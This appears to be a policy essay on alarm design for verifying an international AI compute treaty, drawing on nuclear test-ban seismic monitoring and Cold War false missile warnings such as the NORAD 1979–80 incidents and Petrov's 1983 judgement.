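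Kitov searched the recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 again by comparing them with the waves from known earlier events, a method that can find signals about ten times weaker than standard processing can. The reviewed bulletin for those three days contained only one event across a wide area of western China and its surroundings. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and occurred 80 minutes after the disputed signal, about 400 km away. Kitov's search produced 30 candidate events, including 12 on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed the candidates, but most occurred during working hours, which suggests mining or other industry. If the region has several small events a day, finding one on a particular date is not surprising.

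Other public evidence has not settled the question. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of a test that day, but called the images and the seismic data inconclusive. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had other intelligence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of his confidence came from the seismic record.

An inspection might help, but Floyd pointed out that the treaty's tools for such disputes are not available until it enters into force. Even then, inspectors would have to know where to go, and the two sets of coordinates he gave are about 59 km apart, too far for a single inspection area to include both.

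### What a chip verifier could copy

The test ban's division into stages would suit a compute treaty well. Computers discard most single-station detections, analysts review what remains, and governments decide how to respond to the few events that worry them. From 2018 to 2021, analysts had an average of about 163 events a day to review on the third automatic list. A similar team might be able to review the 200 flags a day that the reference fleet would produce at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per daily check. With Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, computers would have to combine or discard most of the flags first.

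A compute treaty should also have a label for insufficient data. If a network tap failed during a suspicious rise in power, the verifier should be able to record that it could not test the explanation, without clearing the chips or presuming the state guilty. Publishing the rules for each label in advance would also help. In the Lop Nor dispute, anyone could check why the CTBTO had not screened a magnitude 2.75 event.

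The "not considered" label would be riskier in monitoring chips. A single explosion must reach a certain size to be useful to a weapons programme, so the monitors lose little by ignoring the smallest tremors. But a training run can be split into many small pieces of work, each below any minimum size. The verifier could skip reviewing each piece individually, but would still have to add them up.

A state can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in an underground cavity, but it can't control the earthquakes that the monitors use to calibrate their system. NET-VISA updates its model every week from the last 60 days of the analysts' bulletin. A chip monitor could not safely do the same, because the inspected state could gradually change its activity to shift the monitor's baseline. The test ban also has many stations outside the country under suspicion, such as the one in Kazakhstan, while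 most of the chip verifier's sensors would be inside the inspected state's buildings.

Seismologists can check their methods against decades of known earthquakes and nuclear tests. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compares the waves from that magnitude 4.8 event with earlier recordings and finds them more like those of past earthquakes than those of past tests. But the archive has gaps at low magnitudes. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, all far larger than the disputed signal of 2020.

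A new compute treaty would have no such archive. The parties could start one by running agreed test violations, some of them disguised, on part of the fleet and recording which checks detected them.

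## What did false missile warnings show about alarm design?

Analysts monitoring the nuclear test ban can spend days on a doubtful tremor, but officers watching for nuclear missiles may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Officers received false warnings fairly often during the Cold War, and declassified records describe several in detail.

In the US system of 1980, infrared satellites looked for the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles a few minutes later. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that most of the data went to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's computers sent results to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup. A missile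 from Soviet territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less.

### Routine and serious warnings

When a sensor picked up something unusual, duty officers at the four command posts discussed it in a missile display conference. If they thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers and started steps to protect US forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. The table gives Hart and Goldwater's counts.

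| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences dealt with natural sources of heat, harmless launches and changes to the sensors. Their number rose from about four a day in 1979 to twelve a day in early 1980. Hart and Goldwater said that keeping the satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch without overburdening the system was a continuing problem. Possible threats came up about every four days, and one threat assessment conference was held for every 37 possible threats.

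The threat assessment conference is the closest equivalent to an alarm under a compute treaty. Two of the four conferences did not involve faulty computers. In one of these, in October 1979, a radar mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

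In March 1980, the sensors correctly detected Soviet missiles on a training launch, but one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) recorded in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, in his memo *False Missile Alerts* (1980), put Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year and said that duty officers quickly dismissed most of them.

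An earlier count makes serious false alarms look much rarer. In March 1978, Brzezinski told President Jimmy Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven since 1960, or one every two and a half years. By contrast, the four threat assessment conferences came within eight months. The two counts may use different definitions, but a rate from a quiet period could have misled anyone planning for 1980.

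NORAD also thought its computers or message lines produced false information two or three times a year. It couldn't be sure, because it had kept no records of these errors before June 1980.

### November 1979: test data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning computers. The system automatically sent the same picture to the other command posts, and the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

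SAC and the Pentagon also received some sensor data that did not pass through NORAD. According to Brown's report to Carter in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), officers there noticed within 60 seconds that the warning did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD gave a formal assessment eight minutes after the data first appeared.

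Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Accounts differ on whether any nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown told Carter that none did, while Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews did and that bomber crews went to their planes. Brown gave his account within two weeks of the incident, though he had an obvious reason to reassure the president.

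Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because NORAD was deliberately running the test software and nobody could explain how its output reached the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

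NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing before the false alarm, but was turned down for lack of money. Afterwards it got a $16 million test centre outside the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

The false alarm also caused a diplomatic dispute. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger." In its reply, the United States called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting and was disturbed by his own government's complacency about false alerts.

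### June 1980: a chip that typed twos

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine missiles on their way to the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and the count soon reached 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because an attack could destroy the planes on the ground within minutes.

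Twelve minutes after the first false reading, the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles. According to a memo from Brown, held by the National Security Archive, the display soon listed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed.

According to Hart and Goldwater, officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But that kind of conference automatically triggered other steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had by then confirmed that there was no threat.

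The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message laid out like a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what the other posts were receiving.

To find the fault, NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June. On 6 June the false missiles reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. GAO lists the incident as another threat assessment conference, but a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says it stayed below that level. In later tests, NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again.

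NORAD made several changes:

- The line-check message got a different layout, with no spaces for missile numbers.
- Software traced each message through its preparation to confirm that the output matched the input.
- A new display showed NORAD's staff what they were sending.
- Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Previously, any sign of an attack had been enough.

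Official judgements of the danger differed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985, GAO officials told Congress that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Both could be right, since starting bomber engines is a reaction but far short of a launch. Hart and Goldwater worried instead about whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

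A famous story about phone calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, is probably about this incident. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, and a chip replacing zeros with twos could have produced the figure of 2,200.

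### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, led the staff who monitored the satellites' signals from a bunker near Moscow. His job was to check the warning and report to his superiors at the warning system's headquarters.

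According to Chatham House, a London policy institute, data from other satellites in the system matched the first warning, and the computer gave it the highest reliability rating. That rating made Petrov more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions. Bad weather prevented visual confirmation. He reported a false alarm, and later assessments concluded that it was caused by sunlight reflected onto the satellites' infrared sensors.

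Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) gives Stanislav Petrov's three main reasons for judging the missile warning false. A real first strike would have involved a barrage of missiles, he doubted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. He also felt that the United States would not launch a sudden attack this way.

We can express his reasoning with Bayes' rule, using invented numbers. Suppose he thought there was a 1% chance of a surprise attack in any year and expected the new system to give one false alarm a year. Before he considered the details, the odds that an alarm meant an attack would be 1 to 100. Those odds already include his doubts about the system, because a less reliable system gives more false alarms. His other two reasons adjust the odds as likelihood ratios.

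| Evidence | Chance if the attack is real | Chance if the alarm is false | Odds of an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | 1% | 50% | 1 to 5,000 |
| Nothing on radar once the missiles should be in view | 5% | 100% | 1 to 100,000 |

Radar could detect the missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so an empty radar screen in the first minutes provides almost no evidence about whether an attack is under way.

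Petrov later said he thought the odds were "50/50", which probably describes how the decision felt rather than the actual odds. With these numbers, an alarm showing five missiles would be as likely to be real as false only if the system gave one false alarm every 5,000 years. Nobody could have had that much confidence in Oko, which had entered service only the year before and had already lost 12 satellites.

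Other officers might have started from different odds. In a 1981 speech released by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he was leading the country, and weeks before Petrov's shift the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner. If fear had led an officer in this example to put the yearly chance of an attack at 10%, the odds of a real attack after seeing only five missiles would still be 1 to 500.

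#### Would his report have started a war?

The evidence is weak for the common claim that Petrov saved the world, or "averted nuclear war", as Physics Today puts it. Pavel Podvig, a historian of Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that nobody would have launched anything based on that warning.

Podvig points out that Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch. Alerts went automatically to higher command centres, which checked them using their own procedures. False alarms were fairly common. Even if the leadership had believed the warning, it would first have issued a preliminary command, which only made it possible to transmit a launch order. It would then have waited for direct evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding to fire.

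Chatham House also reports that the Soviet Union is believed to have planned to launch under attack, not on a warning alone. But it thinks the incident could easily have led to war, given the tension at the time. It is unclear whether the General Staff had already received the satellite alert automatically. If it had, Petrov's report would have helped resolve an alarm his superiors already knew about.

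Podvig's view seems more convincing, because the popular version skips several steps that he describes. But his view is still a judgement about what frightened leaders would have done, which nobody can test. Petrov's report may have prevented a preliminary command that would have brought Soviet forces one step closer to a launch. Preventing it would be a considerable achievement even if war was unlikely.

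The Soviet leadership did not openly acknowledge the incident, which became public only in the 1990s. Petrov said in 2004 that if he had received a medal, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers. The secrecy protected the designers and kept outsiders from learning about the fault. The Soviet system reportedly later compared these satellites' warnings with data from a satellite in a different kind of orbit.

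### January 1995: a notice that did not arrive

The fourth case began on 25 January 1995, when scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. By the usual account, a Russian radar crew thought it could be a missile from a US submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Officers followed the rocket for several minutes until they could tell it was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how serious the incident was.

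Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. The radar had worked correctly, so the main remedy was better handling of launch notices. Chatham House takes the incident as evidence that sharing information helps prevent misunderstandings even when relations are friendly.

A compute treaty could easily have the same problem. An operator might tell its government about an unusual training job weeks in advance, but the notice would be useless if officials didn't enter it into the monitoring software before the job began. The software would still be comparing the chips with last month's declaration.

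### False alarms in a crisis

Officers resolved all these warnings in peacetime, but doing so could be harder in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious tension with Moscow.

Two studies tried to model this danger. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott used US false-alarm records in 1986 to study whether a false alarm during a crisis might last longer than the time available for a decision. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler modelled accidental war between the United States and Russia with fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a larger one. They assumed that crises and false alarms each happen at random at some average rate. A simplified version of this kind of model is:

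mistaken launches per year = share of time in crisis × serious false alarms per year × chance that an alarm is not resolved in time × chance that leaders then launch

The second number, about 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year, comes from Hart and Goldwater's counts. The other inputs are invented. If a crisis is under way 1% of the time, 5% of serious alarms are still unresolved when time runs out, and leaders launch in response to one in ten of those, a mistaken launch would happen about once every 7,400 years.

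But a crisis could change the other three numbers. Both sides move forces and hold exercises, which gives sensors more to detect. Officers have less time if enemy submarines are closer, and leaders are readier to believe a warning. If each of the three numbers triples during a crisis, the launch rate rises 27-fold, to one in about 270 years. A model that uses peacetime figures will therefore underestimate the risk, and its inputs are so uncertain that its result is only a rough guide.

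At the 1979–80 rate, officers would hold about eight conferences on possible threats during a 30-day crisis, and there would be a 20% chance of at least one threat assessment conference, even if the crisis itself caused none. A verifier should also expect some false alarms to coincide with tense periods. If a bad update flags thousands of chips in the same week that a rival announces a breakthrough, officials will be tempted to connect the two.

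### Confirmation by different sensors

The US warning system relied on dual phenomenology, which means detecting the same event through two different physical effects. An infrared satellite detects the heat of a rocket motor, and a radar detects an object in flight. In 1960, echoes from the moon caused a false missile warning at a radar in Greenland. In 1983, reflected sunlight caused false warnings from Soviet satellites. Neither source of error would have triggered a false warning in the other type of sensor.

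If two sensors have false-alarm rates *a* and *b* per period and fail independently, both will give a false alarm in the same period at a rate of about:

*a* × *b*

Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in one ten-minute period out of 1,000. Each sensor alone would produce about 53 false alarms a year. If the system sounds an alarm only when both sensors trigger in the same period, it would give a false alarm about once in 19 years.

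A shared computer or message line can remove most of this gain. If a fault in a shared part makes both sensors appear to give a warning at a rate *c*, the combined false-alarm rate becomes roughly:

*a* × *b* + *c*

If the shared part fails in this way in one period out of 100,000, there will be a false alarm every 1.7 years instead of every 19. The shared part will cause about ten in eleven of these, so better sensors would barely reduce the number.

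Both American computer failures were of this kind. In November 1979, four command posts saw the same false attack on their displays, which made a local glitch seem less likely, but all four displays relied on NORAD's computers and so provided only one piece of evidence. In June 1980, the chip sent different numbers to each post, and the disagreement helped expose the fault. Each time, the best check was the sensor data that reached SAC and the Pentagon without passing through NORAD.

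Even that protection was incomplete, because only the satellites and the main radar for submarine missiles sent data directly to all four command posts. The other sensors, including the radars for land-based missiles, sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts had no separate radar data on those missiles.

Requiring two sensors to agree increases the chance of missing an attack. If each sensor detects 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, both will detect only 81%. The officer also has to wait for the slower sensor. This is why SAC started its engines on a single warning but would not have launched an attack on one.

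### What transfers to chips

Like missile warning systems, a verifier could measure different physical effects by pairing power sensors with network taps. But if both send their readings through one server, a single software fault could produce convincing but false evidence of a secret training run. At least some of the raw readings should reach the verifier by a separate route, as the direct sensor data reached SAC.

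The NORAD failures also suggest precautions for the monitoring software. A verifier will want to test its alarms with simulated violations, as NORAD was doing in November 1979. These tests should run on a separate system where possible, and each test record should carry a label that makes the live system reject it automatically. A message that only confirms a line is working should not look like an alarm with the numbers set to zero. Both the verifier and the inspected state should be able to see exactly what the system has sent.

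Petrov's argument about the number of missiles applies to training too. A run at the illustrative limit should affect power use and network traffic on 5,000 chips at once. Suppose the power sensors suggest such a run, but working network taps show nothing unusual. If the taps miss 10% of real runs and show nothing unusual 99% of the time when nobody is cheating, that result cuts the odds of a violation to about a tenth of what they were.

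The argument is weaker against a careful cheater. An attacker could not have hidden hundreds of missile launches from the satellites, but a state can disguise training or split it into smaller jobs. If the disguise works against the taps 80% of the time, detecting nothing on them cuts the odds of a violation by only about a fifth. The verifier should treat a missing footprint as strong evidence only if it has tested how well its instruments detect disguised runs.

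The biggest difference between the two problems is the time available to check a warning. Five minutes of checking uses a sixth of a 30-minute missile flight. A full day of checking gives a secret run another 5,000 chip-days, or about 1.1% of the illustrative limit, so the verifier usually has time to repeat measurements and ask the operator for an explanation. SAC had a good reason to send crews to their bombers before anyone understood the warning, but a compute treaty would rarely have as good a reason to escalate automatically. Delay matters more if a run is nearly finished or the operator could erase the records. In those cases, the system could preserve the records automatically while people investigate.

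## Who should see an alarm, and what should happen next?

American missile-warning officers took a doubtful signal through a series of conferences, each with more senior people than the last. A compute verifier could use a similar escalation ladder at a slower pace. Each case would start with a computer, move up only if the evidence got stronger, and close when someone confirmed an innocent cause.

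The table shows a ladder for the reference fleet of 200,000 chips, checked once a day with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 per check. All the figures are illustrative. The last column shows how often the fleet could reach each step if nobody is cheating.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who learns of it | Deadline | What closes the case | False-alarm allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic recheck | One flag | Nobody, but both sides' computers log it | 1 day | A repeat check passes, on a different instrument if possible | 20 a day |
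| Repair record | The recheck fails too | The operator's engineers and the verifier's duty analysts | 3 days | A logged fault fits the flag, and the chip passes after repair | 5 a day |
| Joint technical review | An alarm: the flags cross a threshold for the fleet or a cluster, or exceed the fault budget | Named engineers on both sides | 10 days | Both teams confirm an innocent cause | 4 a year |
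| Formal consultation | The review finds no sufficient cause, or the operator withholds records | The officials responsible for the treaty in each government | 5 days | The state gives an explanation that passes a test | One in 5 years |
| Inspection | The explanation fails, or the state gives none | Ministers | 10 days | Inspectors account for the chip time in question | One in 20 years |
| Finding | The inspectors' report | Heads of government | 15 days | The parties reach a judgement, or record that the evidence is insufficient | One wrong finding of a violation in 1,000 years |

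The alarm comes at the third step because that is the first step that requires the inspected state to answer. With the thresholds worked out earlier, chance alone would cause about one alarm every ten years. Most of the four alarms a year would therefore come from common-cause faults, such as bad software updates.

The later allowances assume that engineers explain 19 in 20 false alarms, that consultation settles three-quarters of the rest, and that one inspection in 50 wrongly leads to a finding of a violation. These rates can be multiplied together only if each step brings new evidence. If the same faulty sensor misleads the recheck, the review and the inspectors, a false alarm could pass through every step and end in a finding of a violation.

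Each extra step also adds another chance to miss a real violation. If people wrongly close 10% of real cases at each of the last four steps, about 66% of the violations that raise an alarm will end in a correct finding.

The deadlines have to fit the length of a training run. If a 5,000-chip run raises an alarm on its first day, inspectors finish about 25 days later, when the run has used 28% of the illustrative limit of 450,000 chip-days. If the alarm comes after two weeks, the run has used 43% by the time they finish. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model still provides information, but comes too late to serve as a warning.

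### Two cases on the ladder

Suppose the fleet raises 25 flags one day, scattered over 19 buildings, which is well within the normal range. The computers repeat the checks overnight, and 18 of the chips pass. Repair records explain six of the other seven flags: three worn fans, two faulty power sensors and a job that needed more power than the operator had estimated. Nobody can explain the last flag, so it counts against the fault budget, and the operator replaces the chip. Government officials are not told about any of the 25 flags.

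The verifier still adds all 25 flags to its long-term totals. In the cumulative-sum test described earlier, each such day adds three to the running total. After two weeks of such days, the total would cross the threshold of 41 and raise an alarm, although no single day looked unusual.

In the second case, the operator installs new firmware in one building of 5,000 chips, and an hour later 400 flags appear there. The building normally has one flag every two days. The case goes straight to joint technical review, and engineers on both sides receive the same list of chips, times and firmware versions.

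The update seems the likely cause, but the operator installed it only in this building, so a new job there could also explain the flags. The engineers pick 200 of the flagged chips at random and restore the old firmware. The next day, none of those 200 raises a flag, while 196 of the other flagged chips still do. The verifier then installs the new firmware on a few of its own chips, runs a known job and gets the same excess power readings.

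These tests show that the firmware caused the flags, but they don't show that the building was doing only its declared work. A state that knew about the fault could have started a secret run at the same time. The engineers therefore check the network records and rerun a random sample of the declared work. If both match what was declared, they close the case and record the 400 flags as one incident.

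If 190 of the 200 chips had continued to raise flags under the old firmware, the update could not have been the main cause. The operator would then have until the tenth day to help find another explanation before the case went to formal consultation. An operator might refuse to restore the old firmware because the update fixed a serious security hole. This could be a good reason, and the engineers would then have to rely more on the verifier's own chips.

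Even a genuine fault can help a cheater hide some computing. If the power readings for the whole building are unreliable for ten days, 50,000 chip-days go unchecked. Four such incidents a year would leave 200,000 unchecked, or 44% of the illustrative limit. The parties should therefore cap the chip time that each innocent explanation can account for, unless a separate sensor was working throughout.

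### Malice, fault or bad software

Engineers could identify the cause in the firmware case because they could switch it on and off. With many failed checks, they have nothing they can test this way. A failed check does not show whether the cause was attempted cheating, a hardware fault or bad software, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem.

In Cankaya's design, the inspected state stores detailed records of its work, and the verifier receives only a digital fingerprint of each. For an audit, the state supplies the records that the verifier selects, and computers trusted by each side rerun the work in a sealed room. The audit can fail in three ways:

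- The record is missing or does not match its fingerprint. Cankaya counts this as an outright failure by the state.
- The record matches, but rerunning the work gives a different result. The state may have declared the wrong settings or misdescribed the work, or there may be a technical problem.
- The two sides' computers disagree. No result leaves the room, and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

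In the last situation, the faulty computer could be the verifier's, so the ladder should not always require the inspected state to explain a failure. The state should have to explain a missing record, because keeping it was the state's job, although a single missing record is more likely to result from a broken disk than from cheating.

Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that reliably show whether a failure came from technical error or malice. But Cankaya considers what counts as an "investigation" partly political and leaves it out of scope. The ladder above is one way to fill that gap.

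No ladder can resolve every alarm. NORAD never reproduced the failure that put a test attack on its live screens, and a chip that corrupts one result may never do it again. The parties need to be able to record a case as unresolved, without clearing or accusing the state. They should also count these cases, because a compliant state that averages one false consultation every five years has only about a 2% chance of having four or more in five years.

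### What an investigation costs

Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to an ambiguous result. The verifier can ask for clarification, concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, use more intrusive methods or demand that the state switch off its chips. The parties can also impose part of a penalty. This discourages a state from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove, but it will sometimes punish an honest state for a fault nobody could explain.

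Concentrated checks take up staff and machines. Baker and colleagues argue that this burden encourages the inspected state to keep good records, since good records lead to fewer investigations. But a hostile verifier could use repeated investigations to disrupt a rival's industry.

A pause can be much more expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, stopping a 5,000-chip building for ten days would waste $2.4 million of chip time. Stopping the whole reference fleet would waste $96 million, not counting harm to customers. A pause also proves nothing about chips unknown to the verifier.

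The inspected state may worry more about its secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a compliance test can return just a yes or no, which is one bit of information. A longer answer would help explain a failure, but a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm or some private data, though stealing a large model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, could take terabytes.

Daley warns that routine records can also be revealing, since patterns of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing base is, and regular compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. At five repair records a day, the verifier would collect about 1,800 a year, and it could analyse them later with better software. The records should contain only what the verifier needs to test the explanation, such as the type of fault and the date of repair.

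A dishonest verifier could even use a fault as a signal. Its computer in the audit room has access to confidential data but may send out only the agreed result. The verifier could program it to disagree with the state's computer whenever a model has more than a trillion parameters. The disagreement would look like a malfunction, but the verifier would learn from it that the model was that large. This one-bit leak gives the inspected state a reason to want a small fault budget.

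The leak could be larger if the verifier also learns which checks failed. There are about 4.5 billion ways to place three faults among 3,000 checks, so the choice of checks could carry about 32 bits. That is far too little to copy a model, but enough to encode its size and the date its training began. If the verifier learned only the monthly number of faults, from zero to three, the leak would be at most 2 bits. The verifier would then not know which checks to investigate, so the state might agree to identify the failed checks only when the number was unusually high.

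### Who decides to escalate?

A government may hesitate to accuse a powerful rival, even with good evidence. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They report that states have tended not to request challenge inspections (inspections of suspected violations) when a great power backs the suspect. They recommend letting unusual computing activity trigger these inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

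It seems right for a published threshold to trigger joint technical review automatically. The verifier's government then can't suppress an alarm to protect a trade deal, and opening a review is not a hostile act. Automatic inspections would be riskier. A faulty chip once led Strategic Air Command bomber crews to start their engines, and a treaty's first thresholds will probably be wrong. Until the parties have several years of data, officials should decide whether to inspect.

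The parties also have to decide who runs the review. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database and finds that states inspected each other directly in 58 of 61 arrangements under two-party treaties. International bodies ran only 21% of all arrangements, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues conclude that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. However, thirteen cases are not many, and the pattern may partly reflect treaty size, because treaties with many members are more likely to have both challenge inspections and an international body.

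Under a treaty between the United States and China, the two countries' own engineers would probably review alarms at first. Baker and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Krass that recommended a standing commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. Such a commission could run the joint technical reviews. Its members would already know each other and the equipment when the first serious alarm came, which should make an innocent explanation easier to accept. If more countries joined, they could add a neutral secretariat, whose conclusions would be harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

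### Who sets the thresholds?

The parties could write alarm thresholds into the treaty, delegate them to a joint technical body, or let each state choose its own privately.

An alarm threshold written into the treaty is hard to manipulate but also hard to correct. Suppose the treaty sets it at 40 flags a day, and the fleet then doubles to 400,000 chips. An honest fleet would now average 40 flags a day and would trigger a false alarm about every other day. To keep the original allowance of one false alarm in 40 years for this test, the threshold would have to rise to 67.

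A joint technical body could make that change in days. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have a similar body choose and update the methods that verify how states use their chips. Their draft treaty also lets the parties change its limits on training after it takes effect. Only a small number of parties, starting with the United States and China, need to agree to a change, so that the rules can adapt quickly.

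Such a body would have a lot of power. Under the draft, operators must switch off their AI hardware if the body judges that current methods can't provide enough assurance, so a technical decision about a threshold could shut down a country's data centres. With only two governments in charge, either could presumably block an update it disliked.

Each state will have its own private threshold for when its intelligence is cause for worry, whatever the treaty contains. A state should be able to raise such a worry in formal consultation, but a threshold that nobody else can check should not trigger an automatic review.

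It is probably best for the treaty to set the allowances and the size of violation that the system must be able to detect, and for the joint body to calculate thresholds that meet both. If no threshold can meet both, the body should report this to the governments, because only they can decide which requirement to relax.

Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders check that an alarm followed the rules and see any later changes to them. There is a stronger case for keeping a detector's details secret, such as the power pattern it looks for, because they would help a cheater disguise a violation. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could keep sensitive test methods confidential while publishing its conclusions and their uncertainty. The parties could handle detectors the same way, though the public would then have to trust the panel.

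### Trials and test violations

The first thresholds will be based on laboratory data, so the treaty should start with a trial period in which an alarm leads only to a technical review. Over six months, the reference fleet would produce about 3,600 false flags. If the flags were independent, the verifier could estimate the honest rate to within about 3%, which is more precise than the 7% needed in the earlier example to keep hidden work below the limit.

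The false-alarm rate at the top of the ladder is much harder to test. To be 95% confident that false consultations happen less than once every five years on average, the parties would need 15 years without one. They will have to estimate the rate from the lower steps, by recording how often rechecks, repairs and joint reviews fail to find the cause of an innocent flag.

A trial also does not show whether the system can catch a violator. To test that, the parties need seeded violations, the agreed test violations suggested earlier. Running 20 a year, each on 500 chips for three days, would use 30,000 chip-days, or 0.04% of the fleet's yearly capacity. If the verifier catches all 20, it can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 86% of similar runs.

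The analysts shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may look harder than usual. But an undisclosed test could cause the kind of confusion that occurred at NORAD in 1979. A few people on each side could hold a sealed list of the tests and check it before any case went to formal consultation. Test violations would also teach the inspected state which disguises work. The verifier could run its most sensitive tests on its own chips instead, although those tests would be less realistic.

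Each software change can make part of this work outdated. Suppose the operator installs an update on 10,000 randomly chosen chips and waits ten days. At the old rate, those chips should raise about ten flags. Chance would produce 20 or more only about one time in 300, so if that many appear, the engineers should investigate before anyone installs the update elsewhere. They should keep the old baseline for comparison and never recalibrate on chips that are part of an open case.

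*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends starting AI verification with a limited system that the parties can expand quickly. Past nuclear inspections also show the danger of leaving a system limited. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite being inspected.

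### Three inspections or seven?

Joint trials can show what each threshold would catch and how many false alarms it would cause, but Daley argues that they can't settle whether the result is good enough. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and calls "adequate" verification a political settlement about how much risk to accept.

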